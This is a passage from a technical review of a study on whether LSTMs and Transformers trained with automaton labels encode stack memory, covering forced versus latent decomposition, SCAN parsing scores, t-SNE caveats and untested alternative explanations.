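Each head takes an input v, which is either $h_t$ or part of it, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its inner layer is twice as wide as v. This layer means the head can decode labels that a linear probe would miss, so a high score doesn't show that the labels are linearly readable.

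The loss adds up the errors of all the heads:

$$L_{\text{oracle}} = L_{\text{symbol}} + L_{\text{state}} + L_{\text{stack}}$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. For Dyck, $L_{\text{state}}$ is always zero because there is only one state.

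Shi and colleagues don't specify whether $L_{\text{stack}}$ is the sum or the average over slots. For Dyck-(3,5), a sum would give the stack five times as much weight against the next symbol. To check whether such weights matter, they also trained networks on Dyck-(5,m) with a loss that learns its own:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{symbol}}}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{L_{\text{state}}}{2\sigma_2^2} + \frac{L_{\text{stack}}}{2\sigma_3^2} + \log(\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_3)$$

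The three σ's are trainable numbers here. Raising one of them reduces the weight of its term, and the logarithm stops the network from lowering the loss just by raising all three. The researchers repeated this training from five random starts for each of four values of m, and the main conclusions did not change.

### Forced and latent decomposition

Under forced decomposition, $h_t$ consists of m + 1 segments, one for the state and one for each slot. The state head reads only the state's segment. The stack head reads the slots' segments one at a time, with the same weights for each. At step 4 of the running example, it should output `{` for slot 1 (counting from the bottom) and ε for slot 2. The paper doesn't list the segments' widths, but the size formula suggests one number for the state and eight for each slot.

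Under latent decomposition, each slot has its own head with its own weights, and every head reads all 41 numbers in the vector, so the network can put the information about a slot anywhere in it. In both set-ups, the head for the next symbol reads the whole vector because the legal next symbols depend on both the state and the stack.

For Dyck-(3,5) with α = 1, the two set-ups compare as follows, if each stack head chooses among all eight stack symbols:

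| | Forced | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| What the stack head reads for one slot | the 8 numbers of that slot's segment | all 41 numbers |
| Number of stack heads | 1, shared by all slots | 5, independent |
| Trainable numbers in the stack heads | 280 | 20,540 |

The set-ups differ in what a head reads and in whether the slots share a head. The segments determine where a slot's symbol must be readable. The shared head restricts how the network can encode the symbol, because the same weights must recognise `(` in every segment. With independent heads, the network could use a different code for `(` in each slot.

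Giving each slot its own segment and its own head could separate the two effects. The opposite combination, one shared head that reads the whole vector, can't work unless the head also receives the slot's number, because otherwise it would get the same input and give the same answer for every slot. Shi and colleagues don't report a network with separate segments and separate heads, so we can't tell from their comparison alone which of the two changes made the LSTM's stack accuracy fall so far under latent decomposition.

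Forced decomposition requires slot 1's symbol to be readable from slot 1's segment, but it doesn't keep information about other slots out of that segment. An LSTM's gates use all of $h_{t-1}$ to compute each entry of the next vector, and the next-symbol head can use every segment at once. A perfect score therefore shows that each item is present in its assigned segment, but the item may also be present in other segments.

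### Training and scoring

Shi and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001 for 200 passes through the data or until the networks stopped improving. They report four scores.

- State accuracy is the share of steps at which the network predicts the correct control state.
- Stack accuracy is per-slot accuracy, with empty slots counted. If a network puts `[` instead of `{` in slot 1 at step 4 and gets the other slots right, it scores 4 out of 5 for that step.
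- Language-modelling accuracy is the share of predicted next symbols that are legal.
- Classification accuracy is the share of whole strings that the network correctly accepts or rejects.

The language-modelling score is more lenient than the training target. After `( [`, the target is the symbol that actually comes next, `]`, but the score also accepts any of the three opening brackets. A network that always predicted `(` would score 100% on the running example without storing anything about earlier symbols. On Dyck strings in general, its prediction would be incorrect only when m brackets were already open.

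For the classification task, Shi and colleagues paired each legal string with a corrupted, illegal version, so guessing would be right about half the time. A separate head classifies each string from the hidden vector at the last position. Phase 0 trains a new network on classification alone, while phase 1 starts with a network that has already been through oracle training.

The comparison is meant to show whether learning the automaton's memory helps a network recognise the language. But oracle training also includes predicting the next symbol, so an improvement in phase 1 may not come from the state and stack labels. Separating the two effects would require a third group of networks, trained first to predict only the next symbol.

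Oracle training also omits illegal strings, because the automaton has no further configuration once it has rejected a string. But to classify an illegal string, the network has to detect the error, which may come at any step, and retain that information until the last position. Sun and colleagues added a trap state to label this situation, while the automata of Shi and colleagues have no equivalent.

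### Parsing commands with an extra token

The last task uses SCAN, a dataset of simple English commands that Lake and Baroni released in 2018. A typical command is "jump left and turn opposite left". Networks usually translate these commands into sequences of actions. Shi and colleagues instead have networks follow a shift-reduce parser, which reads a command word by word and uses a stack to store the grammatical categories of the parts it has read. A reduce step replaces one or more of these categories with a larger one.

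Some of the grammar's rules turn one category into another without reading a word, which makes the parser nondeterministic. After "jump left", for example, the stack holds the category D, a verb with an optional direction. The correct next step depends on a word the parser hasn't read yet. If that word is "opposite", the parser uses D to build a VP, but if it is "and", the parser must first turn D into V and V into S.

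The solution is to insert an extra token, "reduce", into the command wherever the parser has to make such a move. Each input then has only one possible effect on the stack:

| Input | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|
| jump | U |
| left | D |
| reduce | V |
| reduce | S |
| and | CP |
| turn | CP, D |
| opposite | CP, VP |
| left | CP, V |
| reduce | C |

These stacks come from the paper's example, but in the padded command printed with it, the first two reduce tokens come after "and", where they don't match the stacks. The step for "turn" also skips a reduction. In the grammar, "turn" is first a U, so a strict version would need another token to make it a D.

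The tokens make the task easier by revealing something about the words to come. For example, a reduce token after "jump left" rules out "opposite" as the next word. But SCAN is harder than Dyck in another way. Although its automaton has a single state, its seven stack symbols are categories that never appear in the input. A decoder can fill the slots for a Dyck string by copying earlier brackets, but for SCAN it has to work out the category of a whole phrase.

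For this task, Shi and colleagues report stack accuracy as parsing accuracy and measure next-symbol prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Perplexity is 1 if the network always assigns probability 1 to the correct symbol, and 2 if it always splits its probability evenly between the correct symbol and one other. Shi and colleagues report using 16,728 training commands and 16,728 test commands. SCAN has only 20,910 commands, and its standard random split leaves 4,182 for testing, so either the test figure is a mistake or the test set contains commands from training.

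## What the label-trained networks learned

The LSTM and the Transformers predicted the automaton's state and stack about equally well when each stack slot had its own segment of the hidden vector, with the LSTM often ahead. When every prediction head read the whole vector instead, the LSTM's stack accuracy fell sharply and the Transformers' fell much less. Shi and colleagues give exact scores only for the SCAN parsing task; for the four artificial languages, they provide plots and describe the main differences.

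### Forced decomposition, language by language

The LSTM's lead was clearest on Parity and $(wcw^r)^n$. On Parity, an LSTM can track the state by switching between two values at each 0, whereas a one-layer Transformer has to compute it from the whole prefix at once. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found signs that trained Transformers count the relevant symbols and then check whether the count is even or odd. Their accuracy dropped on strings whose count had been rare in training, while an LSTM's stayed perfect.

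In Parity, both 0 and 1 can follow almost any prefix, because a later symbol can still correct the count. A network can therefore score close to 100% on predicting legal next symbols without tracking the state.

On $a^n b^n$, the decoder predicted the state about as well as the LSTM, and the encoder did slightly better than both. The automaton is in its first state after an `a` and in its second after a `b`, so a network that reads from left to right should predict the state easily. Shi and colleagues conclude that seeing later symbols helps, even though the earlier ones should be enough. Perhaps the labels ran one symbol ahead instead, as they do in one of the paper's diagrams. The LSTM and the decoder would then have to predict when each run of a's ends, while the encoder sees the next symbol.

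On Dyck, where the state is trivial, the networks reached similar stack accuracy. Good stack predictions did not always bring perfect next-symbol predictions on Dyck or on $(wcw^r)^n$. The exact stack determines which brackets are legal, but stack accuracy is an average over slots. With 40 slots, a wrong bracket at the top lowers accuracy at that step by only 2.5 points, even though the top bracket determines which closing bracket may follow.

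On $(wcw^r)^n$, the LSTM had the best results for the stack. For the state, its results were close to the Transformer decoder's and slightly worse than the Transformer encoder's. The Transformers had only one layer, which may have limited their results, since Yao and colleagues' look-up method needs two.

Shi and colleagues conclude that an LSTM needs no external memory to represent a bounded stack. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* supports this conclusion for both LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM and a Transformer trained on Dyck-(4,8) with the top of the stack as the label each reached 100% accuracy, though the Transformer scores in that study are generally from the best of 20 runs.

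### Latent decomposition and the checks on it

Shi and colleagues compared forced and latent decomposition on the three languages that use the stack. On Dyck and $(wcw^r)^n$, the LSTM's stack accuracy was far lower under latent decomposition than under forced, while the Transformers' accuracy was about the same under both. On $a^n b^n$, the smaller Transformers lost accuracy too, but larger ones lost less, while the LSTM's loss remained large. The stack in $a^n b^n$ holds only a's, so the LSTM had trouble even when the stack recorded only a count.

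The researchers also trained larger networks to check whether the original ones were too small. With four layers and α = 4, the hidden vector for Dyck-(3,5) grows from 41 numbers to 164. The LSTM and the Transformers still had similar stack accuracy under forced decomposition, and the LSTM still fell behind under latent decomposition. The results were similar on $(wcw^r)^n$ with 3, 5 and 10 character types. For the artificial languages, the researchers compared the two set-ups only in the smallest networks and in networks with both more layers and a larger α, so we can't tell whether depth or width helped the Transformers on $a^n b^n$. The larger networks were also generally worse at recognising strings and predicting legal symbols, which the researchers attributed to their being harder to train.

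The LSTM's stack accuracy on Dyck-(5,m) dropped in the same way with learned loss weights, so a poor balance between the three losses is not the cause.

This is also the only experiment for which Shi and colleagues report repeated runs. Repetition matters because Transformer training on automata can be very unstable. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* shows runs whose accuracy fell during training. The LSTM's drop appears in three languages, at two sizes and across five random starts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A modest difference between two Transformers, each trained once, is much less reliable.

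An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that the drop means the LSTM had lost the brackets. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) trained an LSTM to predict the type of a closing bracket, with no stack labels. They then fixed its weights and trained a second LSTM to recover earlier brackets from $h_t$ and $c_t$ together. For the fourth-to-last symbol, the second LSTM got the bracket's type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the bracket was still open and 33% of the time if it was already closed, compared with 50% for guessing. The first LSTM had kept the brackets that a stack would hold and was discarding the rest, without any forced split.

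### Parsing scores on SCAN

The SCAN results put numbers on the difference between the two set-ups (accuracy is in per cent, and lower perplexity is better).

| Network | α | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, latent | Points lost | Perplexity, forced | Perplexity, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 91.30 | 16.61 | 74.69 | 2.705 | 2.705 |
| LSTM | 4 | 91.30 | 35.00 | 56.30 | 2.706 | 2.708 |
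| Transformer decoder | 1 | 91.02 | 76.61 | 14.41 | 2.710 | 2.713 |
| Transformer decoder | 4 | 91.30 | 90.56 | 0.74 | 2.708 | 2.710 |
| Transformer encoder | 1 | 99.84 | 72.39 | 27.45 | 1.020 | 1.014 |
| Transformer encoder | 4 | 99.99 | 99.29 | 0.70 | 1.002 | 1.001 |

Deep nesting can't explain the LSTM's loss. Under the paper's grammar, the parser's stack never holds more than three categories, and Lake and Baroni (2017) report in *Generalization without Systematicity* that the longest command has nine words. SCAN also isn't too hard for LSTMs in general. Lake and Baroni trained an LSTM with two layers of 200 units to translate commands into actions, and it got 99.8% of new commands right on a random split. It had no attention, so everything it used from the command had to pass through its memory.

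In their abstract, Shi and colleagues call the effect of latent decomposition on the Transformer "marginal". That fits the Transformers with α = 4, which lost less than one point. With α = 1, the decoder lost 14 points, and the encoder, which had made almost no errors, lost 27. These losses are large, though still far smaller than the LSTM's 75 points. A larger α nearly eliminated the loss for the Transformers but raised the LSTM only from 16.61 to 35.00.

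Three of the forced scores, from two LSTMs of different sizes and a decoder, are exactly 91.30, which suggests that the labels set a ceiling. In the paper's worked example, the stack holds U after "jump", where the next word is "left", but has D on top after "turn", where the next word is "opposite". If all the labels work this way, the correct category for a verb depends on the next word. A left-to-right network could not always get it right, but an encoder could because it also sees the next word, and the encoders did reach almost 100%. The LSTM may therefore have learned everything about the stack that a left-to-right network could.

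### Next-word prediction did not register the loss

With α = 1, the LSTM's perplexity was 2.705 under both forced and latent decomposition. Its stack accuracy fell by 75 points and its next-word predictions got no worse. All eight results for the LSTM and the decoder lie between 2.705 and 2.713, probably close to the best that a network can do without seeing the next word. (The encoder's perplexity is near 1 because its input includes that word.)

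On SCAN, under latent decomposition, the LSTM predicted words slightly better than the decoder at both sizes, despite its far lower stack score. This fits poorly with Shi and colleagues' view that the LSTM's failure to separate the state and the stack items is central to its weaker performance on real tasks. SCAN is only a small artificial version of English, and its test commands may overlap with the training ones, but it is the most realistic task they tried.

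Conversely, good next-symbol predictions don't guarantee a correct internal model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random stores nothing about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

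Vafa and colleagues also trained Transformers on directions from New York taxi rides. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the hidden vectors seemed to encode the car's location. But the street map they reconstructed from the Transformers' outputs included impossible streets, and route planning broke down when they introduced detours. They therefore test longer continuations, checking whether a model allows the same further directions after two routes to the same intersection and distinguishes between routes to different intersections. A similar test on the two SCAN LSTMs could show whether the 75 points affected their behaviour.

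In the experiments in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), networks rarely succeeded at a task without a readable state. Networks chose some of the symbols that a hidden automaton read, and earned a reward if it finished in an accepting state. Allchin then tried to read the automaton's state from the network with a linear probe. Among 103 automata in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, as in Parity, the probe failed on 86. In most of those 86, the reward was also weak. The SCAN LSTM's combination of good predictions and a low stack score is less usual.

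### What the t-SNE plots can show

Shi and colleagues also plotted the LSTM's hidden vectors for Dyck-(3,5) in two dimensions, with a different colour for each stack. Clusters tended to have one colour each under forced decomposition, while many more had several colours under latent decomposition. The researchers interpret the mixed clusters as a sign that the stack heads failed, and say this mixing prevents the LSTM from learning the correct stack operations.

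The plots come from t-SNE, a method that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It tries to keep neighbouring points together. For each vector $x_i$, it turns the distances to all the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, up to a constant factor, to get one number $p_{ij}$ for each pair. For the points $y_i$ in the plot, it computes similar numbers with a different formula:

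$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

It then moves the points to minimize $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The widths $\sigma_i$ depend on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. This setting is different from a language model's perplexity.

Earlier proofs, cited by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, established that well-separated, roughly spherical clusters in the data do appear in the plot. But the plot doesn't show how well separated they were. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the first formula by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 within clusters and 9 between them therefore give the same plot as 1,001 and 1,009, where the clusters barely exist. Bergam and colleagues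 use this to prove that every plot with clear clusters could also have come from data with almost none. Their construction can need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so the result doesn't carry over directly to thousands of vectors with 41 numbers each.

A t-SNE plot depends on the perplexity setting, even for simple data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) got clear clusters from random noise at a perplexity of 2. They also showed that cluster sizes mean nothing and that the distances between clusters may not mean anything either, and they recommended comparing plots at several perplexities. Shi and colleagues show one plot per condition and don't give the perplexity.

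Mixed clusters are harder to interpret than clean ones, because points that are close in the plot may be far apart in the data. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that this happens to most points when the data are spread evenly over a sphere of very high dimension and t-SNE finds its best possible layout. In the paper's numerical examples, t-SNE mostly separated two large groups but lost the local structure inside each.

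A head could tell two stacks apart even if a faithful plot put them in the same cluster. Suppose 40 of a vector's 41 numbers vary widely with the latest symbols, and the last one differs slightly according to the bottom bracket. The vectors for `( [` and `{ [` would then lie close together and share a cluster, but a head could separate them by giving the last number a large weight. The stack score is therefore much better evidence than the plots that the heads failed. The plots do indicate that, under forced decomposition, vectors with the same stack probably lay close together, but they can't show that mixing prevented the LSTM from learning anything.

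### Why string recognition is a doubtful measure

Shi and colleagues found that networks with good state and stack scores could be poor at recognition, even though accepting or rejecting strings is what a PDA does. They give several reasons for not using recognition to compare LSTMs with Transformers.

Recognition requires more than the automaton's memory. A string can be illegal in Dyck-(3,5) because a closing bracket has the wrong type or no partner, or because a sixth bracket opens while five are still open. The researchers suspect that an ordinary classifier may be unable to separate all these cases from the legal strings. An LSTM also has to carry information about an early error through every later step, while a Transformer can attend back to the error. The researchers think this difference is the main reason the LSTM's recognition accuracy fell more abruptly than the Transformers',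 and it makes any comparison depend on string length.

The ranking also depended on network size. On Dyck, the two kinds of network switched places at recognition between one layer with α = 1 and four layers with α = 4, but the conclusion from stack accuracy stayed the same.

A later study defends recognition. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, point out that the theory of formal languages concerns machines that accept or reject strings, so experiments meant to test its claims should do the same. They trained five-layer networks of about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. For the languages closest to those above, the results were:

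| Language | Transformer, mean | LSTM, mean | Transformer, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Dyck-(2,3) | 70% | 91% | 82% | 98% |
| $w\#w^r$ | 64% | 74% | 87% | 95% |

The means cover ten runs with the best training loss for that network. The best scores come from 40 networks chosen using somewhat longer strings. An LSTM that gets 98% on Dyck-(2,3) can evidently retain information about an error over hundreds of symbols, so the steep decline Shi and colleagues observed is not a fixed limit of LSTMs.

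But recognition accuracy also depends on which illegal strings are in the test. The Transformer did worst on illegal strings only one or two edits away from a legal one. Butoi and colleagues made about half of their illegal strings by editing legal ones and drew the rest at random, whereas Shi and colleagues made all of theirs by corrupting legal ones. A different mix of illegal strings could change the gap between the networks. Recognition accuracy is the right measure of whether a network has learned a language, but a poor measure of whether the stack can be read from $h_t$.

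### Recognition after oracle training

The last reason to distrust recognition is that Transformers may recognise strings without working like a PDA. To support this, Shi and colleagues compare recognition accuracy with and without prior oracle training. Oracle training generally improved the LSTM's accuracy, most of all on Dyck, but reduced the Transformers' accuracy on $a^n b^n$ and Parity. The Transformer results are hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' earlier claim that both kinds of network will benefit greatly from the more detailed labels.

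The LSTM's improvement makes sense, because recognition provides only one label per string. Allchin found something similar on Parity with another recurrent network. When that network was trained with the weaker of two learning algorithms and only a reward at the end, it did no better than random play, and a probe could not read the state. Five times as much training didn't help. When the same type of network received the correct state as a label at every step, it learned to predict the state perfectly, even on strings four times as long as those in training.

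Some of the improvement could still come from the next-symbol part of oracle training, but work by Butoi and colleagues makes this less likely. They added next-symbol losses to recognition training and found no consistent benefit, and one such loss lowered the LSTM's accuracy on Parity. However, their networks learned both tasks at once instead of one after the other.

The Transformers' decline is weaker evidence than it seems. In Parity, a string is legal exactly when the state after its last symbol is "even". A Transformer that predicted the state correctly on both legal and illegal strings would therefore have the answer in its last hidden vector, however it had computed the state. If recognition still got worse, either the Transformer had not learned the state reliably or the second round of training had disrupted what it had learned.

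The encoder could get a perfect state score on the training strings and still have no way to recognise the language. Oracle training uses only legal strings, in which the total number of 0s is even, so the encoder can find the state at any position by counting the 0s still to come. At the last position none are left, so this method always gives "even", including for an illegal string.

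## Why the LSTM's stack score fell without a forced split

Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the LSTM's "inability to decompose the latent representation space". They argue that an LSTM does not divide its hidden vector into a part for the control state and a part for each stack slot unless training forces it to.

A short argument shows that some choice of weights would let the latent heads read the stack from an LSTM. The lower score therefore suggests that training did not find such weights.

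### Every forced solution is also a latent solution

Take an LSTM and its heads after forced training on Dyck-(3,5). The hidden vector has 41 numbers, one for the state and eight for each of the five slots. The following steps turn this network into one with latent heads:

1. Keep all the LSTM's weights, so that every $h_t$ stays the same. Keep the next-symbol head too, since it reads the whole vector in both set-ups.
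2. Make five copies of the shared stack head, one for each slot.
3. Let each copy read all 41 numbers. The copy for slot j keeps its old weights on the eight numbers of segment j and gives the other 33 a weight of zero.
4. A latent head has 82 inner units, while the forced head has 16. Give the 66 spare units outgoing weights of zero, so that they have no effect.
5. Widen the state head in the same way.

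If $P_j$ is the matrix that picks out segment j, the new heads satisfy

$$\mathrm{head}_j^{\text{latent}}(h_t) = \mathrm{head}^{\text{forced}}(P_j h_t)$$

The two networks make identical predictions on every string, including test strings. Because both set-ups use the same loss, the best latent training loss can't be higher than the best forced one:

$$\min L_{\text{latent}} \leq \min L_{\text{forced}}$$

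The LSTM that scored 16.61% on SCAN could therefore have scored 91.30% with different weights, so a lack of capacity in the LSTM or the heads can't explain the drop. Either optimization failed, and training stopped at a higher loss than the best available, or generalization failed, and a low training loss did not carry over to new strings.

Because the loss adds up several terms, a latent network could still predict the stack less accurately if that improved its predictions of something else. The SCAN results show no sign of this, because the state is trivial there and the LSTM's perplexity was the same in both set-ups.

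Training-set scores would distinguish the two kinds of failure, but Shi and colleagues don't report any. Their SCAN figures are weak evidence of an optimization failure. If the test set really had 16,728 different commands out of SCAN's 20,910, at least three quarters of them were also in the training set. An LSTM that had learned its training commands as well as the LSTM with a forced split did would then have scored about 68%, even if it got every new command wrong. Overfitting by the much larger latent heads is also unlikely to be the cause, since the Transformers had heads of the same size.

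The 16.61% score is strangely low. If it measures accuracy per slot, as in the other tasks, a head that always predicted ε would score far higher. In the worked parsing example, which has three slots, that head would get 15 of 27 right. Even a poorly trained head usually learns the most common label. So either the SCAN score measures accuracy on whole stacks, or something unrelated to decomposition went wrong in that run.

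LSTMs can get stuck on bracket tasks. Sennhauser and Berwick, who trained theirs without stack labels, found that the starting weights were crucial for avoiding bad local minima, which are settings that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. They got consistently good results by training first on strings of 50 symbols and then on strings of 100.

### An LSTM that learned the stack without a forced split

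An earlier experiment shows that training can succeed with nearly the same setup. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained an LSTM on strings of up to 50 symbols with two types of bracket and at most ten open at once. One part of the network predicted which symbols could legally come next. Ten separate linear heads took the whole hidden vector as input, and each predicted whether one stack element was a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing.

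A head got credit for a string only if it was right at every step. The heads could predict the stack elements on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 52 to 150 symbols. They were weaker than the heads of Shi and colleagues, which had a hidden layer, and no part of the vector was assigned to a slot.

This result rules out a general inability of LSTMs, although the two experiments differ in ways that may matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues used only two bracket types and gave the stack loss a weight of 1/20. In their main experiments, they also tried about 56 settings for each dataset, while Shi and colleagues describe one training recipe. The loss weight alone probably doesn't explain the different results, because the latent LSTM still did poorly on Dyck-(5,m) with learned weights. Shi and colleagues cite the earlier paper for its results on bounded depth but don't discuss its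 stack heads.

### What counts as decomposition

A network can keep the slots apart to different degrees. In the strictest case, each slot has its own entries in the vector. Forced decomposition requires this layout, and the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues has it in its cell state. This layout suits an LSTM because the gates act on each entry separately.

A looser possibility is that each slot has its own subspace, a set of directions that may each involve many entries. Let u be a vector with one segment per slot, and suppose the network produces $h = Au$, where A is an invertible matrix that mixes all the entries, so that no entry of h belongs to a single slot. If the first layer of a head applies the weights $W_1P_j$ to u, another head can still get the same result by applying $W_1P_jA^{-1}$ to h.

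A latent head can therefore undo any invertible linear mixing, although it may be hard to train if the mixing matrix A is close to singular. If the LSTM had stored all the slots and only mixed them linearly across the whole vector, well-trained latent heads would have read them. The low score means that $h_t$ lacked some of the stack, that it held the stack in a more complicated form, or that the heads failed to learn a code they could have read.

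In the third case, the slots share the same directions, so there is no linear decomposition. One example is the code described earlier, which stores a stack in the digits of one number. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found something similar in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are related to LSTMs but have one state vector instead of two. Each network was trained to read up to nine random symbols from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them, without labels for the contents of its memory.

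The researchers looked for a subspace for each position in the sequence. They replaced its contents with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They did the same for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. They also trained a feed-forward probe to read the whole sequence from the vector at once. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Width of the vector | Network's own accuracy | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Feed-forward probe |
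|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 98 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The widest network separated the positions without being forced to. Its gates closed sharply on different entries at different times, so each position had its own coordinates. In the network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each symbol's vector had the same direction at every position in the sequence, and only its size depended on the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the largest symbol before it can read the next. Edits designed for this representation worked 87% of the time at width 64.

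Another network of the same width was not allowed to see its own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, which made peeling impossible. It learned a code that the feed-forward probe read with 95% accuracy, so lack of space was not why the small network used the onion code. How a network has to retrieve its memory can thus determine whether a probe can read it.

Latent training pulls an LSTM toward two different kinds of code. Training the stack heads favors a code that makes all the slots readable at once. Predicting the next symbol mostly requires the top of the stack, and the lower symbols only have to become readable after later pops. An onion code would suit that, since a stack returns symbols in reverse order and Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code can do the same. They expect such codes to be useful in LSTMs too, but they tested only GRUs, and copying a sequence is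 not the same as maintaining a stack.

### Rival explanations

A complete explanation has to account for two gaps, between forced and latent decomposition and between the LSTM and the Transformer.

Having too few examples of deep slots can't cause a large drop in per-slot accuracy. An independent head learns only from examples in its own slot, while a shared head can learn to recognise `(` from all the slots together. In short Dyck-(5,10) strings the tenth slot is almost always empty, so its independent head would see very few brackets, but it would almost always be right if it always answered ε. The Transformers' heads had just as few examples, and they did much better. A lack of examples could do more harm to exact-stack accuracy. Bhattamishra and colleagues allowed for this problem by also scoring each element only on strings deep enough to contain it.

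**Competing gradients.** Under forced decomposition, an error in one slot directly changes only that slot's segment of $h_t$. Under latent decomposition, every head tries to change the whole vector, and the heads may want opposite changes. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) notes that tasks may compete for the same hidden dimensions when capacity is limited, and gives a way to measure the conflict. If $g_k$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of two losses with respect to the shared weights, the losses conflict when

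$$g_k \cdot g_l < 0$$

When $g_k \cdot g_l$ is negative, a small gradient step on one slot's loss increases the other slot's loss. The conflict rate is the share of recorded training steps at which this product is negative. According to *PiKE* (2025), a study of how to mix training tasks, conflicts are common when training small language models and rare when training large ones. The networks here are tiny, so conflicts may be common in them too. The experiment with learned loss weights doesn't rule out this explanation, because it used a single weight for the whole stack. Weighting each slot separately couldn't remove a conflict either, because multiplying the losses by positive numbers doesn't change the sign of $g_k \cdot g_l$.

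The LSTM may suffer more because its $h_t$ feeds into the gates at the next step, so a change that helps one head can disturb the memory behind all later predictions. In a one-layer Transformer decoder, only the heads use $h_t$; later positions do not. The SCAN results partly fit this account. A larger vector nearly removed the Transformers' loss, as expected if the slots had been competing for space. It helped the LSTM much less, so space was not the LSTM's main problem.

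Conflict is also a better explanation for poor optimization than for poor generalization. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict early in training predictably harms a task's optimization, but found no clear link between that conflict and how well the network then does on new data.

The heads read $h_t$ but not $c_t$, and an LSTM can keep most of its stack in $c_t$ by using the output gate to hold it back from $h_t$. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes a related problem on $a^n b^n$. During a long run of one symbol, the entries of $h_t$ approach their limits of −1 and 1 too soon to keep the count, while $c_t$ can go on growing. The nearly constant $h_t$ steadies the gates, which helps the LSTM count, but it gives a classifier little information. This is consistent with the LSTM's drop on $a^n b^n$, where the stack is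 only a count. The explanation doesn't apply to the Transformer, which has no cell state.

The forced heads also read only $h_t$, yet they scored highly, which weakens this explanation. An LSTM can also update its stack without hiding it. The LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues would still work on Dyck-(3,5) with its output gate open for every slot. It would push by writing to the empty slot just above the highest full one, and pop by erasing the full slot that has an empty one above it. The hidden vector $h_t$ contains enough information to set the gates in both cases.

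Gradients and gates may jointly explain both gaps. To store one stack slot, an LSTM needs a group of entries whose input and forget gates act together and whose output gates stay open so the heads can read them. Forced decomposition chooses this group in advance and sends each slot's errors directly to it. In latent training any entry could serve any slot, so early on several heads may push the same entry toward different values. A decoder can avoid this problem by using attention to look up each slot anew. If this explanation is right, the LSTM could maintain a split, but training often fails to find it. This claim is weaker than Shi and colleagues' and is consistent with both the containment argument and the LSTM that succeeded in 2020, but nobody seems to have tested it.

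### The missing two-by-two experiment

No published work appears to replicate, criticize or directly test the claim about LSTMs. Later papers cite the study, including *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025). The newer decoding experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues use Transformers, so they can't show whether the LSTM result holds.

The most useful test would add the two missing combinations: separate heads that each read one segment, and a shared head that reads the whole vector together with the slot's number. In the code that Shi and colleagues published, a single option switches from forced to latent, and the instructions describe no way to run either combination. The explanations predict these stack scores for the LSTM:

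| Explanation | Own segment, separate heads | Whole vector, shared head | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of deep slots | low | high | errors mainly in deep slots |
| Competing gradients | high | low | a higher conflict rate between slots in the LSTM than in the Transformer |
| Failure to form groups of gates | high | low | failure even when the conflict rate is low |
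| Stack hidden in the cell state | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | latent heads succeed once they also read $c_t$ |

The shared head in this experiment would have enough capacity. For Dyck-(3,5) it reads 41 numbers plus five that mark the slot, so by the usual rule it has 92 inner units. Each slot can have 16 of its own, 80 in all, with large negative weights switching off the units for the other four slots. This arrangement can match the forced solution arbitrarily closely. A low score in any of the four combinations would therefore again suggest a problem with training rather than capacity.

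The researchers could also copy a forced solution into the latent set-up, using the five steps above, and continue training from there. If the SCAN score stayed near 91%, that would mean ordinary latent training had failed to reach weights that good. If the training loss kept falling while the test score dropped, the problem would be generalization.

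## How to read a stack-decoding score

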